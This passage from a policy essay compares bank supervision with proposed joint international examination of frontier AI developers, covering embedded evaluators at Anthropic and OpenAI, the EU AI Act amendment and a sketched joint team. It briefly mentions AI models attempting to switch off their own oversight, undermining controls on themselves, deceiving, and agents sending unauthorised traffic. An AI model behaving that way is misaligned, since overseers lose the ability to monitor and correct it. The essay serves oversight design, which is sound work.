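The other members have reason to expect Washington to refuse a joint team, given the dispute over British access in September 2026 and the American center's duty to resist foreign rules. But Washington backed down in that dispute within weeks, and its center had already worked with the British institute on a Chinese model. Washington might accept a joint team to use British expertise and make foreign governments more willing to buy American AI. Developers might also prefer one thorough examination to separate questions from London, Brussels and Tokyo.

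China is not in the Network, and a team could not enter DeepSeek's offices without the Chinese government's consent. Outsiders can test the models whose weights DeepSeek publishes, but they can't see its training methods or unreleased models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, so even rivals sometimes accept inspection. But those inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build them, while an examiner who reads an AI developer's training records might learn what its competitors want to know.

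The first teams would therefore probably cover only developers in the United States and allied countries. Those developers could object that examinations would slow them down while Chinese rivals carried on. The objection would be strong against a team that could stop a release, but much weaker against one that only examined and reported.

### What the team would measure

An ECB team can compare a bank's capital with a required percentage, but AI examiners have no equivalent number and no common rulebook. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators inside a developer should see or how they should report their findings.

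METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's assessment of its mid-July models in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the company that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Both sides had seen extensive internal data and could still reasonably disagree, whereas bank examiners who disagree about a capital ratio can go back to the loan files.

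METR also estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. Its central estimate was roughly twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, but this ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If a law required extra safeguards once the pace had doubled, whether it applied could depend on the choice of method.

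Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a way to work without a common number. The developer makes specific claims about safety, and the evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring software catches 95% of a model's attempts to switch off its own oversight. The examiners stage 200 such attempts, and the software catches 170, or 85%. If the claim were true, the software should have caught about 190, and fewer than 180 would be very unlikely. The examiners can therefore reject the claim without first agreeing on how good a monitor should be.

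The developer would choose claims it expected to meet, much as large banks preferred statistical models that produced low risk weights. A joint team's members would have to agree on the subjects every developer must address, and eventually on minimum results. They could start with the subjects, which should be easier to agree on.

### Secrets and fast-changing models

Everyone on an ECB team can normally read the bank's files. On a joint AI team, American members might know from classified tests that a model can attack a particular control system used in power stations, but be forbidden to tell a Japanese colleague. The colleague would then have to sign a report without seeing its most important evidence.

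METR dealt with a commercial version of this problem in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence they found most informative, and they described in general terms which important evidence they could not discuss. A joint team could do the same with classified material, stating whether a conclusion depends on evidence that some members have not seen. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend a similar rule for records of decisions about AI, under which governments may classify a record's contents but not its existence.

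Even evaluators with good access can struggle to keep up with new releases. METR published its view of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. If a developer releases an important model every three months, examining one model a year misses three out of four.

Testing finished models also comes too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have detected the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also matters how a developer monitors a model that only its own staff use.

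A permanent team could follow these changes as an ECB team follows a bank between its annual reviews, but working on site would not guarantee that it spotted problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. To have a good chance of doing better, outside examiners would need the logs and enough time and staff to read them.

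### The AI Act amendment of 2026

The nearest real case of centralised AI supervision is in the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and expanded the AI Office's responsibilities from 2 August 2026. The law distinguishes models, such as GPT-6 Astra, from systems built on models, such as ChatGPT. The Commission already had exclusive responsibility for supervising general-purpose models. The AI Office now also has exclusive responsibility for systems built on a model from the same company or group, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

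The AI Office supervises ChatGPT, but if a Portuguese firm builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, the Portuguese authority supervises the tool. National authorities also supervise AI in several areas even when one company makes both the model and the system. These areas include critical infrastructure, policing, border control, the courts, some uses in finance, and regulated products such as medical devices.

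For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal its rooms. National judges can review these inspections only on the same narrow grounds that apply to ECB inspections. If a company resists, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day.

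These powers have limits. The Office may enter only premises in the EU, so its inspectors could search a developer's Dublin office but not its San Francisco headquarters. The power of entry was also granted for supervising AI systems, so it may not cover inspecting an unreleased model. Legislators have also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the earliest of which will not apply until December 2027.

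### How the AI Office differs from the ECB

National staff have a much smaller role at the AI Office than in the SSM, where national examiners belong to every bank's team and national supervisors hold most of the votes on the Supervisory Board. The AI Office may bring in experts and investigative teams from national authorities only if those authorities agree. The authorities must help with inspections when the Office needs it, but they don't vote on its decisions. An authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act. The Office must answer within four months and may decline if it gives reasons.

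This makes it harder for national authorities to protect one another, as the EBA's members may have done in the Danske Bank vote. It also gives the Office fewer people to draw on. Losing local knowledge matters less for AI than for banks, because a model is the same in every country. Local staff would still be useful for testing safeguards, which can work less well in some languages.

The amendment promises the Office "adequate" resources but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules. The ECB has a steadier income because it charges the banks it supervises an annual fee, whether or not they have broken any rules.

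The AI Office is also less independent than the ECB. It is part of the Commission, whose members negotiate trade with the United States and want European AI companies to grow. They might go easy on an American developer to avoid a trade dispute, or on Mistral because it is European.

The amendment lets the Office wait before opening proceedings. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that an earlier draft would have required the Office to open them on reasonable suspicion, but governments made this optional. It remains optional in the final law. This helps an office with limited staff set priorities, but it also makes forbearance easier to defend.

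The amendment passed quickly, with the new powers applying less than nine months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*). Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The EU already had a suitable body, a legal basis that did not require unanimity, and exceptions for areas that governments guard closely, such as policing, although no government was facing a failure it could not afford and no creditor was demanding control.

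Governments also had less to give up than in banking. The regulation mentions delays in setting up national authorities, so some countries handed over work they had barely begun. Centralising may be easier before national bodies have built up staff, habits and industry ties. That may apply to AI institutes, which are still young, but the evidence is a single case from a union that already made common laws.

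In *The SSM Is Not a Panacea*, Gauci, a Maltese lawyer writing about crypto firms, objects to copying the SSM in other fields. He regards it as an emergency measure for banks and governments that were weakening each other. He accepts that central supervision may be justified where firms can pass serious risks on to others, uniform treatment is essential, and countries share the financial cost of failure. The most advanced AI developers meet the first two conditions, but countries do not share the cost of their failure. Gauci would prefer more peer reviews and joint priorities. These would suit most AI products, but the Danske vote is a reason not to rely on them for the most dangerous ones.

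### Evaluators inside the developers

Private evaluators have recently gained some of the access that government institutes lack. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's and cited bank supervision as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun working this way.

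Anthropic gives METR generous terms by the standards of outside testing. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

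Anthropic could remove anything not already public from the reports METR published in November, a broader right than under the October terms. METR had spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help competitors. The October terms might have kept some of this evidence in the reports, though probably not details of how Anthropic builds its models.

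OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments are narrower. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the scheme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

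| Arrangement | Examiners | Basis for access | Scope | Power to stop a model or restrict the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people from a non-profit | Agreement with the company | Risks, incidents and safety practices | None |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Agreement with the company | Whether models undermine controls | None |
| Transluce at OpenAI | On-site staff for six weeks | Agreement with the company | Quality of internal alignment tests | None |
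| SAFE AI Act draft | US government evaluators | Law, if Congress passes it | Work inside the developers | The government could block dangerous models |
| ECB joint supervisory team | ECB and national staff, permanently | Law | The whole bank | The ECB can restrict business or withdraw the licence |

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the bank comparison leaves out the independence and powers that bank supervisors have and the private evaluators lack. A bank supervisor does not depend on any one bank for funding. It can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately stop the bank from doing something. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) adds that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gives METR. The paper predates the October terms, but those terms do not resolve the concern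 about revocation.

METR can publish a disagreement with Anthropic, as it did over the early-warning threshold, whereas bank supervisors rarely publish such judgments about a single bank. Publication is especially useful to host governments, because a public report helps the Japanese government as much as the American one. But the report can come too late, since embedded evaluators have no general duty to warn foreign governments before they publish.

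The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy news site Transformer, a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of the measures would start only after 18 months. The draft has one Republican backer and is far from becoming law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, which he thinks could make blocking a dangerous release harder than it is today.

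The SAFE AI Act would provide the access and powers that private evaluators lack, but it would not remove home-country bias. The United States would know far more than its allies about models they all use, much as the Bank of Italy once knew more about UniCredit than the German authorities did. The evaluators might also face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the existing center's staff have been reporting informally to the White House. How much the Act helped other countries would depend largely on whether it let foreign examiners join the American ones.

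### An illustrative joint team

The following design is an illustration of how the banking model might work for one American developer. No government has adopted it.

The team has twelve members. The American center, the British institute and the AI Office each send three people, Japan sends one, and one seat rotates among smaller members of the Network such as Kenya. The smaller members decide which of them gets the seat, so the American center can't leave out a country that matters little to the developer but depends heavily on its models. Each institute pays its own staff, and the developer pays none of them.

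A Canadian leads the team. Canada is not the developer's home country, but it belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so its government could clear the lead to read most of the classified evidence. A British lead would be more awkward because Google DeepMind, a competitor of the developer, is based in London. The lead serves for two years, a shorter term than an ECB coordinator's, because the developer and its models change so quickly. An American deputy handles contact with US agencies.

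The joint team works in the developer's offices on access terms like METR's. It can read logs and internal test results, question staff, and test models during training and before release. It may not copy a model's weights or take information about training methods out of the building. The developer makes safety claims on an agreed list of subjects, and the team tests the most important ones.

The AI Office's staff need a special rule, because a developer may be less frank with people whose employer can fine it. They take part in the examination, and the Office may use the team's final findings to open a case, but it must then obtain the underlying documents through its own legal powers. An agreement that forbade the Office to act on a breach would be worse, because the Office would be promising in advance not to enforce the law.

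All team members see commercially confidential evidence. Only members with the right clearance see classified evidence, but the others learn its subject, how serious the finding is, and whether the team's conclusion depends on it. The Japanese and Kenyan members therefore sometimes get a grade for the finding's seriousness without seeing the evidence behind it. Governments with diverging interests can distort these grades, as in Holthausen and Rønde's model, so at least two cleared members from different countries must confirm each one.

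Suppose a joint team finds that a monitor catches 85% of a model's attempts to switch off its oversight, when it should catch 95%. Two examiners from different countries write the finding, and the developer has five working days to correct factual errors. The American, British, European, Japanese and rotating members then vote, with one vote per authority and three votes needed to adopt the finding. The Canadian lead votes only if an abstention causes a tie. The Americans can attach a dissent but can't block the report. All the participating governments receive the report on the same day, and a public summary follows within 30 days, without details that would help an attacker.

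The vote settles only what the team found. The AI Office could use its own powers to demand a correction in the EU, while Britain could warn its hospitals but not order the developer to do anything. A joint examination would therefore lead to separate national decisions, a weaker arrangement than the SSM. In an urgent case, any two members from different countries could send a warning to all the governments at once, without waiting for a vote.

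If the US government withdraws its staff from a joint team supervising an American developer but leaves the developer free to cooperate, the other governments' staff can continue. If it orders the developer to shut them out, as happened to the British institute in September, they can't overrule that order. The participating governments would agree in advance that the team's lead must announce the loss of access within three days and name the models the team has not examined. They would also stop buying those models for hospitals, power grids and other critical services until the team regained access. The EU's AI Office could use its powers to request documents and, where EU law allows, restrict the models.

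This threat is credible for a few weeks, but less so if the withheld model is the best available defence against hackers, because refusing it may hurt the host more than the developer. Exceptions for urgent defensive use would weaken the threat, but without them governments would probably abandon the rule the first time one of them needed the model.

| Part of the design | What it would require |
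|---|---|
| Staff exchanges, a common lead, shared methods | An agreement between the institutes, with each government's approval |
| Access to the developer | A contract; a right the developer could not end would need US law |
| The AI Office's participation | Probably new arrangements for sharing confidential material with officials from outside the EU |
| Classified evidence | Security agreements and clearances, possibly new treaties for some members |
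| Joint findings without a veto | An agreement would do while the findings are advisory; binding ones would need a treaty or national laws |
| An order to stop a release worldwide | US law; the EU can restrict a model only in its own market |

The developer and the participating governments could agree to set up an advisory joint team. If Congress took up the SAFE AI Act, it could include a clause letting foreign examiners join the American evaluators, which would give the team a firmer right of access. That would concede much less than accepting a foreign authority's orders, but Congress would still have to let foreigners read the files of the country's most valuable technology companies.
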